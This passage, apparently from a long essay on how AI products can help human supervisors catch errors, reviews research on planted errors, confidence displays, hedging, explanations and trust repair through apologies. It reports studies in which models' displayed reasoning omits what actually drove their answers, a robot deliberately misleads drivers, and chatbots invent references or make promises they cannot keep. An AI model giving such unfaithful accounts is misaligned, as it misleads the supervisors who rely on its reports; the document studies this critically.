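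Evidence from airports is thinner. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports using projection than at those without it, but the performance data is classified. More is known about how well projection scores measure a screener's skill. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more projected threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. But screeners found projected threats more often than real ones, so the scores overstate how many real threats they would catch.

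One reason may be that some projections look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through another object, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Buser and colleagues add that a screener who hears that no threat was projected may assume the bag is safe. When a user reviewing AI outputs flags one that nobody planted, the software should therefore display a message that it may be a real error.

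Publishing the conditions in which a system fails takes less work, and it can direct checking to where the errors are. In Kelly and colleagues' test, visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, so someone who checked only the answers that depended on visual perception would still cover that share of the errors. But users may not act on this information. Given Parasuraman and Manzey's findings about instructions, a page in the manual is unlikely to be enough, and a developer would do better to plant errors of the published kinds and see whether users catch them.

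Planted errors also have to change when the system does. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two kinds of target and planted only one kind, detection of the other did not improve. If an update introduces a new kind of mistake, practice on the old kinds may not help people find it.

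## Showing confidence, uncertainty and reasons

Users can learn from published failure rates which kinds of output are risky. A confidence display shows how confident the system is in each output, using a percentage, a colour or a phrase like "I'm not sure". A good display lets people check fewer outputs and still catch as many errors, while a bad one gives them another reason to accept outputs without checking.

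### Directing checks, or merely persuading

Suppose a scan reader gets 48 of 1,000 outputs wrong. Staff have time to check 600 outputs and recognise 80 percent of the errors among those. The developer then adds a display that marks 900 of the 1,000 outputs "98% sure", of which 18 are wrong, and the other 100 "70% sure", of which 30 are wrong.

| What staff see | What they check | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
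| No display | 600 at random | 25 |
| 98% or 70% | only the 100 marked 70% | 24 |
| 98% or 70% | those 100 and 500 of the others | 16 |
| 95% on every output | 300 at random | 36 |

With the display, 100 well-chosen checks catch as many errors as 600 random ones. But if staff skip scans marked "98% sure", they will miss the 18 errors among those outputs, which is why the third row is much better than the second.

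In the last row, the developer shows the tool's average accuracy with every scan. The figure is true, but it is the same each time, so it can only change how many scans people check, not help them choose which ones. If it reassures them and they check half as many, they miss 11 more errors than they did with no display.

### Calibration and discrimination

A display is calibrated if its numbers match how often the outputs are right, so that about 90 of every 100 outputs marked "90% sure" are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts outputs into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

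ECE = sum over groups of (outputs in group / all outputs) × |stated confidence − share right|

Take 100 answers marked 90% sure, of which 78 are right, and 50 marked 60% sure, of which 31 are right:

(100/150) × |0.90 − 0.78| + (50/150) × |0.60 − 0.62| ≈ 0.087

Discrimination is how well the display separates right outputs from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

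The AUC in this example is only 0.59. The developer could reduce the calibration error to zero by relabeling the two groups "78%" and "62%", but the AUC would stay at 0.59. The percentages would then match the actual accuracy, but the display would be no better at showing where the errors are. Marking all 150 answers "73% sure" would also reduce the calibration error practically to zero, with an AUC of 0.5. A vendor who advertises a low calibration error has therefore not shown that the display is useful.

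### What users pick up from the wording

Language models assign probabilities to possible answers, but chat products rarely display them, so people judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about the model's confidence is lost this way. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia.

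The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were worse at telling them apart, with AUCs of only 0.59 or 0.60. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

Some participants saw answers reworded to begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", in three lengths. Their estimates closely followed this wording and also rose with length, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 for a nine-word statement.

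The researchers then kept only the ratings where the model's wording happened to match its confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This only simulated a model that always matches its wording to its confidence, since no participant had used one. People's final answers to the exam questions did not improve. Few of them knew enough to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. A display can show users which outputs to doubt, but users also need a way to check those outputs.

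These models are several generations old, so the gaps may be different now. The effect of length probably matters more now, because text that looks thorough is so easy to produce.

### First-person doubt

Microsoft suggests that product teams use first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", a technique it credits to Kim and colleagues (2024). It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and says teams should test them with actual users.

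In the experiment behind the advice, 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The AI answered four of them correctly. Some participants saw its answers without hedges, some saw hedges on half of the answers, and some had no AI.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
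| "It's unclear, but…" on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | n/a | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording made a significant difference. People without the AI did best, as expected, since the AI was wrong half the time.

The researchers assigned the hedges to questions at random. A hedge therefore held no information about whether that particular answer was wrong, and people did better because they became warier of a system that deserved wariness. With a more reliable system the same hedges could do harm. An exploratory breakdown of the results gives a rough idea of when. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right (from 92.2 to 89.2 percent) and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6 to 52.0 percent). If p is the chance that the answer is wrong, and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, a hedge is worth showing when

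p × 8.4 > (1 − p) × 3.0

which means when p is above about 26 percent. For the impersonal wording the threshold is about 43 percent. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a needless override, the threshold for the first-person hedge falls to about 3 percent. The estimates come from fewer than 100 people per wording, so nobody should build a product on these exact thresholds, but a developer can rerun the calculation with data from its own users.

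The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges). This gives developers a commercial reason to remove the hedges, but people in this experiment gave more wrong answers to medical questions without them.

### When the number is off by ten points

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which city a photo came from, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70 percent of the time for everyone, and only the average confidence shown differed.

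| Average confidence shown | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the displayed confidence was ten points too high or too low, people's accuracy fell by about five points. When it was too high, the rate at which they adopted wrong advice rose from 28 to 41 percent.

Only 26 percent of the people with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29 percent of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. Trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the three groups.

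In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback on each practice answer. About three-quarters now recognised that the AI's confidence didn't match its accuracy. Participants followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, and their overall results were no better. They had come to doubt the AI's predictions as well as its percentages, although the predictions were as accurate as before, so a warning is a poor substitute for correcting the percentages.

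### Finer detail and newer interfaces

A single confidence percentage is a crude summary of a long answer, which may mix facts with guesses. Designers have tried marking the weak parts instead. *U-Lens* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including hedges, statements of confidence, explanations of uncertainty and textual cues about particular passages.

More detail about uncertainty does not reliably help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Different groups saw no uncertainty display, one bar for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty about each one.

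- Shaded words raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 percent, with no sign that the effect was limited to its right answers.
- Scores for each step reduced outside checking. People ran web searches on about 25 percent of questions, compared with 34 percent without a display, and opened fewer of the linked pages.
- None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62 to 66 percent across the four groups with no significant differences.

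Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people with step scores may have searched less because they could judge reliability from the display itself. That would have been a good outcome if their answers had improved, but they hadn't. The displayed information was also weak, because the researchers deliberately used the models' uncertainty scores without adjusting them, and such scores often indicate too much confidence, even for wrong answers. Word probabilities are especially hard to interpret, because a model can split probability between two synonyms while getting the fact right. Marking what matters to the user may work better. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, cite a study in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish faster.

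Warren's team, from Meta and the University of Copenhagen, also ran the largest of these experiments. They showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, accompanied by a label, a percentage, a source note or no indicator. Confidence and source indicators had a small effect on what people thought of the chatbot, and the effect vanished once they learned whether the answer was right. A supervising user has to decide before she learns this, so the earlier effect is the one that matters to her. But the experiment measured perceptions such as trust and perceived accuracy, so it can't show whether the indicators would have helped anyone catch more errors.

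The same team's interviews with eight users help explain why these displays disappoint. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings in one conversation. Even a perfectly calibrated 90 percent would mislead one user, who thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

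### How often current models guess

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. In 2024, *Relying on the Unreliable* reported that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty and that people over-relied on wrong answers as a result. Current models differ widely in how they convey uncertainty.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it with a set of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate as

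guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. People often misread it as the share of all its answers that are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a November rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives figures from late October for the models below. The last two columns and the share of right answers for Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated from the firm's numbers. The last two columns count partly right answers as abstentions.

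| Model | Right | Guessing rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets more of these questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but its answers are about three times as likely to be wrong. Which model is better depends on the job. Carbon gives about ten more right answers per 100 questions than Argon and two or three more wrong ones, so Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

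The questions are hard and test recall, so the error rates are a poor guide to routine work or to a product that looks facts up. The rates can also change abruptly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. After such a change, users have to relearn how seriously to take the model's confident tone, and developers have to recheck any display they calibrated on the old version.

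### Reasons that persuade without informing

A reason gives users something to examine, which a percentage does not, but people also accept reasons without examining them. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In signal detection terms, the explanations changed people's willingness to object rather than their ability to recognise errors. Villavicencio and colleagues, reviewing other work, note that explanations have sometimes been ineffective and sometimes increased over-reliance. In one study they cite, showing people each step of a model's workflow made them more critical but also overloaded them, and their results did not improve.

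A reason can persuade people even if it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a photocopier to let someone go ahead of them. When the person had five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed to a plain request, 94 percent agreed when the person said they were in a rush, and 93 percent agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies". With 20 pages, the empty reason did no better than none. By analogy, an empty reason is probably more likely to sway a clerk approving the two-hundredth routine form of the day than a clinician reading one alarming scan. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no information produced about as much trust in a recommender system as real ones.

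"Our AI weighed all relevant factors in your case" is an explanation of this kind. Given what Steyvers and colleagues found about length, a long restatement of the answer is another.

Citations similarly persuade users who don't open them. In the experiment on first-person hedges, participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64 to 72 percent of answers, but the logs recorded clicks on links for only 31 to 35 percent. One participant reported assuming that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with the AI. Warren and colleagues point out that chatbots sometimes misrepresent or invent the sources they cite. They also cite evidence that people engage more with sources when the interface shows the evidence in place, for example in a drop-down panel, than when it offers only a link. For a supervising user, showing the exact supporting sentence next to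 a claim is far more useful than a row of citation numbers.

### Displayed reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and products often show some of it. This reasoning may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, though it reads like one. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations were plausible and rarely mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25 percent of those cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different, but a developer would need to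 measure them before describing displayed reasoning as the way the model reached its answer.

A user who only wants to check an answer doesn't need to know whether the model's stated reasoning is what produced it. A proof is valid however the model found it, and a sum is right if the items add up. The origin of the reasoning matters when the user wants to find out what influenced the answer. If a model gives lack of experience as its reason for rejecting a job candidate, the recruiter needs to know whether that was the real cause, because the real cause might have been the candidate's age.

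Yu distinguishes whether users get an explanation of an AI's decision from whether the information is accurate, clear and tailored to them. A developer can make a false explanation clearer and better tailored. Users will probably then find it more convincing, so their trust will rise for a reason unrelated to how the system works.

### When reasons help people find errors

Explanations help when they make checking an answer much easier than redoing the task. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with mazes. Solving a hard maze takes a while, but checking a line drawn through it takes seconds, and a line that crosses a wall is obviously wrong. When explanations were this easy to check, people relied less on the AI's wrong answers. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue more generally that explanations improve joint decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's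 answer.

An explanation needs to be easy to check, and it also needs to look different when the answer is wrong. If a model's explanations are as fluent for wrong diagnoses as for right ones, reading them won't help a clinician tell which diagnoses are wrong. An outline around the suspected fracture is better, because she can check whether the bone is broken there. The outline won't help with fractures the tool missed, since it doesn't mark them, or help someone who can't read an X-ray. A seeded-error test can show whether an explanation helps, provided the planted errors come with the explanations the system gives for its own mistakes.

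### Choosing a display

Percentages, words and colours can all be misread. People differ widely over what "very confident" means, and they disagree about what a percentage is a percentage of. Colours are quick to read, but users can easily take green to mean that they don't need to check the output. The least ambiguous form is probably a frequency tied to the user's own kind of work, such as "About 3 in 10 outputs like this one were wrong in tests at this hospital." Such a frequency requires test data, which is an advantage because a percentage that the model made up when prompted looks like a measurement. A developer who displays that percentage untested gives users a false impression, even if the figure happens to be close.

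A warning on every output, like showing 95 percent on every scan, can't direct users' attention to the likely errors. Most developers should show doubt only where the chance of error exceeds a threshold, and set that threshold from the customer's estimate of the harm from each kind of mistake, as in the calculation for hedges. Users may also assume that outputs without a warning have been approved, so the interface should state how many of those outputs are wrong.

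Abstaining makes sense when even a guess labelled as a guess would do more harm than good. If a wrong answer is c times as harmful as a right answer is useful, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). This threshold is 50 percent when c is 1 and 90 percent when c is 9. A specialist who can quickly check a guess may prefer a clearly labelled one to no answer, but a patient reading alone usually can't check it.

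All of these are legitimate ways to change trust, provided the figures behind them are accurate and the display passes the tests of truth, disclosure and errors. Rounding up to help sales, such as showing 80 percent for a system that is right 70 percent of the time, fails the truth test. Li, Yang and colleagues tested that exaggeration. Rounding down to keep people alert is no better, since an understatement of the same size left their participants just as badly off.

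A confidence display that is accurate on average can still mislead, often because the average hides a group for which the tool is less reliable. Suppose a tool marks every reading "90% sure" and is right on 94% of adults' scans and 74% of children's. If a fifth of the scans are of children, the display is perfectly calibrated overall but 16 points too high for children. The developer should calibrate the two groups separately, or have the tool abstain on children's scans until there is enough data to do so.

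If users misunderstand a correct number, the developer should reword it and ask a new group what they think it means. If users understand the number but still miss more errors when they see it, for example because they never check outputs marked "98% sure", the hospital can require checks on a random sample of the high-confidence outputs. If that also fails, the developer can take the number off the main screen and show it only on request. Some users would have used the number well, but hiding it is easier to defend than keeping it on display when it demonstrably leads users to miss errors.

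## Apologies, promises and explanations after an error

A confidence display can warn users before they accept a wrong output. After they find an error, the system can still influence how much they trust its next output, for instance by apologising. Researchers call this trust repair and mostly judge it by how much trust returns. That is a poor measure for users who supervise the system, because an error is evidence about the system and should leave them trusting it somewhat less than before.

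### Kinds of repair

Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes four verbal repairs and a proposed mechanism for each. Compensation is a fifth.

| Repair | Example | How it is supposed to work |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time" | People forgive the system and blame it less |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box that time" | People think the cause lay elsewhere |
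| Explanation | "I mixed up the room numbers" | People learn the cause |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time" | People look to the future instead of the error |
| Compensation | a refund | The payment makes up for the loss |

Apologies, promises and explanations overlap. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology, including an explanation, a promise and an offer of repair. An experiment that compares "apology" with "explanation" therefore usually compares two short scripts rather than two distinct kinds of response.

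Apologies and compensation between people may work partly by changing what the victim expects. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) proposes that they make the cause of the offence seem less likely to recur, so the offender seems fairer and the victim trusts them again. If the cause of an error won't recur, people have good reason to rely on a system again. But a well-worded message can convince them that it won't recur even if nobody has removed the cause.

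*How Can It Be Made Right Again?* (Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger, 2022) defines trust repair as any rise in trust after the offence, and complete repair as a return to the level before it. By that definition, a return to the earlier level counts as complete repair even if the error showed that level was too high.

### How much trust should return

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to calculate how much an error should reduce trust. Beta(a, b) describes a belief about how reliable a system is, where a and b act like counts of right and wrong outputs. The mean is a / (a + b).

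Suppose a user's experience amounts to 18 right outputs and 2 wrong ones. Her belief is Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 90 percent. She then sees two successes and three failures, so her belief should move to

Beta(18 + 2, 2 + 3) = Beta(20, 5), with a mean of 20/25 = 80 percent

If the failures lower her estimate of the system's reliability to 50 percent, a message that brings it back to 80 corrects undertrust. If an apology brings it back to 90 and nobody has repaired anything, the apology produces overtrust, because she will expect about 10 errors in the next 100 outputs when her own evidence suggests 20.

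The system could also earn the 90 percent back by producing 25 correct outputs in a row, since (20 + 25) / (25 + 25) = 0.9. An apology that restores 90 percent at once therefore has the same effect as 25 correct outputs, none of which she has seen.

A verified fix is different because it gives her a reason to set some of the failures aside. If one fault caused two of the three failures, and tests confirm that the developer has removed it, her belief can move to Beta(20, 3), or 87 percent. If the fault caused all three, her belief can move to Beta(20, 2), or 91 percent. If she has only the developer's word and thinks there is an even chance that the fix for two failures worked, her estimate should be about halfway between 80 and 87 percent. The calculation assumes that the old record still applies, which is doubtful after a large update that could have introduced new faults.

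### Experiments on repeated errors

In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 400 people each supervise a robot in an online warehouse simulation. The robot picked ten boxes, and the participant checked each serial number and approved or rejected the box, gaining a point for a correct decision and losing one for an incorrect decision. In four of the five groups, the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns, then apologised, denied the error, promised to do better or stayed silent, depending on the group. In the fifth group, it made no errors.

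Apologies worked better on people who thought the robot could have experiences such as emotions. Each extra point on the scale measuring this belief was associated with a change in trust that was 0.44 points more favourable after an apology, 0.32 after a denial and 0.15 when the robot stayed silent. The difference between denial and silence was not statistically significant.

The robot got three boxes in ten wrong whatever it said, so none of these messages reflected any improvement. The denial was false. After promising to get the right box next time, the robot got the next two right and then made another error. Esterwood and Robert analysed trust ratings and used the scores mainly to motivate participants, although the scores could have shown whether an apology led people to approve more wrong boxes.

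Esterwood reports that in earlier work with the same simulation, no repair fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity after three errors, and denials did worst. Robert, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2023), took this as support for "three strikes and you're out". A robot that picks three wrong boxes out of ten hasn't earned back its old reputation, so the lack of a full recovery need not be a failure of the repairs.

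The scripts may also have had too little detail to show what a good explanation can do. In one experiment with 164 people, described in the University of Michigan's *Robots who goof*, the explanation was "I see that was the wrong serial number", which admits the error without giving its cause.

Esterwood and Robert's 2025 meta-analysis of 22 studies and 3,763 people gives the best overall estimate of how well robots' attempts to repair trust work, because it includes only studies with a comparison group that received no repair attempt. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect was so small that Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful".

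Few of the experiments measured what people did afterwards. *When Robots Say No* (2025) mentions one in which the timing of a repair affected how many people followed a robot out of a building in a simulated emergency. So repairs can probably change behaviour, but people benefit from following a robot only if it is leading them to safety.

### Sad faces and AI doctors

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested a more expressive apology. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam blocks in one task and counted bricks in another. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face on its screen, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100.

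| | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching blocks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

In the fetching task, ratings of the robot's warmth rose above their level before the failure. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly, from the low 50s to the low 60s, although the robot had done nothing in between except apologise. There was no group that received no apology, so we cannot tell how much of this rise would have happened anyway.

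Naderi and colleagues also asked whether people would give the robot another chance at a similar task. Ninety percent said yes after one failure and 63 percent after two. Their answers are closer to reliance than a trust rating is, but they don't measure how carefully people would have checked the robot's next count. Some participants said that on a noisy building site, they would rather have immediate action than an apology.

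For AI systems without a body, the evidence again mostly concerns feelings and intentions. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) showed 512 people in China a conversation in which an AI doctor gave bad advice about fish oil. Average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 on a seven-point scale and recovered to 3.88 after the AI responded. Every participant saw some kind of response, so this study also has no comparison group in which the AI said nothing.

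The response blamed either inaccurate information that the system had retrieved or insufficient information from the user. Overall, people trusted the AI slightly more when it blamed itself (3.99 compared with 3.77). But the highest score, 4.38, went to a doctor with a human-like appearance that blamed the user and offered sympathy. A plain chat window that blamed itself and gave detailed information scored 4.11. The gap between these two scores is small enough to be chance, so a developer would lose little trust, if any, by choosing the response that doesn't blame the user.

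Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed 294 Korean investors through three rounds of simulated financial advice. Among those who received an explanation after a bad recommendation in the second round, trust started at 4.50 out of 7 and ended at 4.75. Among those who saw the same error without an explanation, it ended at 4.73. Han and Ko conclude that explanations help trust recover. The explanation may have changed how trust moved between rounds, but it made almost no difference to the final level. The study measured whether people intended to rely on the adviser, not whether they did.

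Users may prefer one kind of apology from a chatbot without trusting the chatbot more for it. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between pairs of apologies for a wrong booking time, an invented reference or a sexist career suggestion. One version was a bare apology, another explained the error, and an empathic version acknowledged its effect on the user. People generally preferred explanations, but they favoured the empathic version after the sexist suggestion and had no clear preference after the invented reference. Every apology came with a correct answer, whereas a real chatbot may apologise and then make another mistake.

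An apology is also weak evidence of what a model will do next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) had language-model agents play games in which they could cooperate, apologise and pay each other compensation. Neither cooperative wording nor payment was consistently followed by better behaviour. In two trials, a Mistral model expressed regret in the same sentence, once with a payment of 3 and once with no payment.

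### Apologies after a deception

Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, studied a robot that deliberately misled people. In a driving simulation, 341 participants online and 20 in person had to rush a friend to hospital. A robotic assistant warned of police ahead and advised them to stay under the speed limit. On arrival, participants learned that there had been no police, and each saw one of several replies from the robot.

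No reply fully restored trust. The most effective was a bare "I'm sorry" that did not admit the deception. Rogers and colleagues suggest that participants took the false warning for a technical fault because people don't expect robots to lie. Among the replies that admitted the deception, the one that explained the reason for it worked best. The study again measured trust with a questionnaire, so it did not test whether participants would obey the next warning.

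*Trust Violations Due to Error or Choice* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Explaining an error repaired people's view of a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, whereas explaining a deliberate choice repaired only their view of its ability. A company that wants to regain trust therefore has an incentive to describe a choice as an error. If a shopping assistant recommends worse products because their makers paid for placement, saying "Sorry, something went wrong" may well restore more trust than admitting the reason, but it would fail the truth test.

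### What an apology may contain

The Beta example suggests what a legitimate apology should do, which is to give people information that helps them decide how far to trust the system now. They need to know:

1. what failed;
2. what they should check now;
3. what has changed, even if the answer is "nothing yet".

For a tool that reads invoices, the message might be: "Sorry, I read the day and month the wrong way round on three invoices. I've corrected those. Please check the other 14 from this supplier. We haven't fixed the cause, so this could happen again." This may restore less trust than a warmer message, but it shows the clerk where other errors are likely, so she will probably catch more of them.

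A language model asked to explain its mistake can produce a plausible story, but such stories are no more reliable than the reasoning that models display with their ordinary answers. Developers should therefore determine the cause from logs or tests where they can, and otherwise have the system report that the cause is unknown.

Apologies leave out the second item most often. In one example from Ashktorab and colleagues, a chatbot explains that it invented a reference because it writes from patterns in its training data without checking. It then offers another reference, which is correct, but the explanation gives the user good reason to doubt it, and the chatbot doesn't suggest looking it up.

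A statement about what has changed should not overstate what the fix achieved. A delivery robot in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) attributes its error to a smudged camera and adds, "A staff member has cleaned the lens, so this won't happen again." Mentioning the cleaning is useful if it really happened, but the promise is too strong because lenses get dirty again. It would be better if the robot could report that it now checks its lens before every trip.

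### Promises, regret and blame

"I'll be more careful next time" is usually false when it comes from a chatbot. A correction can affect later answers in the same conversation because it remains in the model's input. But in most products the conversation doesn't change the model, and unless the product has a memory feature, the next conversation has no record of the promise. Even a stored note such as "check date formats" helps only if the model retrieves and follows it. Before letting a system make a promise, the developer should be able to identify how the system will keep it.

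The company that builds a system can make promises that the model can't. The philosopher Nick Smith, whose work Ashktorab and colleagues use, lists twelve features of a full apology, including being responsible for the wrong, committing to reform and feeling appropriate emotions. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) calls what chatbots produce quasi-apologies and argues that chatbots are indifferent to whether the apology succeeds. Whether or not that argument is right, the company can investigate the fault, set a date for a fix and answer for missing it, so it can keep or break a promise such as "We've logged this error and will report back by Friday."

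Breaking it would be costly. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which a robot's broken promise reduced trust more sharply than simpler repairs did.

The company can also compensate users for errors. In an online experiment, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) found compensation the most effective way to repair both trust and willingness to collaborate. A standing offer of compensation is a little like O'Neill's shop that takes back socks, because the company loses more money the more often its system fails. A single refund is weaker evidence of trustworthiness, because it makes up for the last error without making the next output any more likely to be right.

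Displays of regret are harder to justify. Esterwood and Robert suggest that designers could make apologies work better by encouraging people to see robots as having conscious experience. They add that this may be deceptive, and that an effective repair could lead people to trust a robot that is no better at the task. Nobody can currently show that a model feels sorry, and even real regret wouldn't fix a faulty date reader. About two-thirds of the participants in *Who's Sorry Now* described chatbots in mechanical terms, so most users may not take a plain "sorry" literally, and it probably misleads few people. But a sad face and a plea for another chance serve only to change how people feel about the machine.

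A system may deny an error or blame the user only when the denial or blame is accurate. If a dose was wrong because the patient had not given her weight, the system should tell her so, though a better system would have asked for it. If the clinician is mistaken, the system should stand by its correct answer instead of apologising. A false denial is especially harmful to a supervising user because it teaches her to doubt her judgement just when she has caught an error. Developers also have little to gain from false denials. Denials did worst in Esterwood's earlier experiments, and in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) they caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation.

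### The case for courtesy

Even a good tool will soon disappoint most of its users. One that is right 95 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 outputs. Suppose it saves a clerk five minutes per document and each error loses her 20 minutes. She gains four minutes a document on average, so if she gives up after the first error, she loses about 33 hours over the next 500 documents. If an apology keeps her using the tool, she benefits. Esterwood makes a similar point to the World Economic Forum about robots that learn from an error but never get the chance to show it.

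The small effect in the meta-analysis also supports leniency, since a repair that barely raises trust is unlikely to cause overtrust. I would be cautious about applying this to chatbots, because most of the evidence comes from robots with short scripts, while a model can tailor its apology to the person and the mistake.

*Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* (Kim, Cha and Jo, 2026) describes a planned experiment to test whether jokes help after small errors and backfire after serious ones. But its outcome measures are again ratings and intentions.

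For a minor error in a low-stakes product, a brief apology with a correction is harmless and often kind. When other people depend on the user's checking, the developer should test the apology's wording as it would any other cue. It can let users find a planted error, show half of them a plain correction and the other half the apology, and then count how many later planted errors each group catches.

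## Choosing a name, an appearance, a voice and a tone

A product's name, appearance, voice and tone accompany every output. They can change how much people trust a system, even though they carry little information about how well it performs.

Some of these features make a system's behaviour easier to understand, as when a robot arm slows before it changes direction. Others are merely pleasant, such as a rounded case or a cheerful greeting. The worrying ones, such as a white coat on a chatbot's avatar, imply competence, care or authority that the system lacks.

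The same feature can belong in any of these groups, depending on what it suggests about the robot and whether that is true. If a robot's head turns towards the spot where its arm is about to move, people nearby can keep out of the way. Eyes painted on the case are decoration, but if a robot with no camera has eyes that seem to watch over a patient, they wrongly imply that someone is looking after the patient.

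In 2014, AJung Moon and colleagues tested gaze cues with a robot that handed water bottles to 102 people. People reached for the bottle significantly earlier when the robot looked at the place where the handover would happen. A cue like this can also show a supervising user that a movement is wrong before the robot completes it. But the gaze has to follow the robot's actual plan, because a robot whose head turns left while its arm swings right is less safe for the operator than one with no head.

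### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla has used the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016. Drivers still have to supervise both products, although neither name suggests this.

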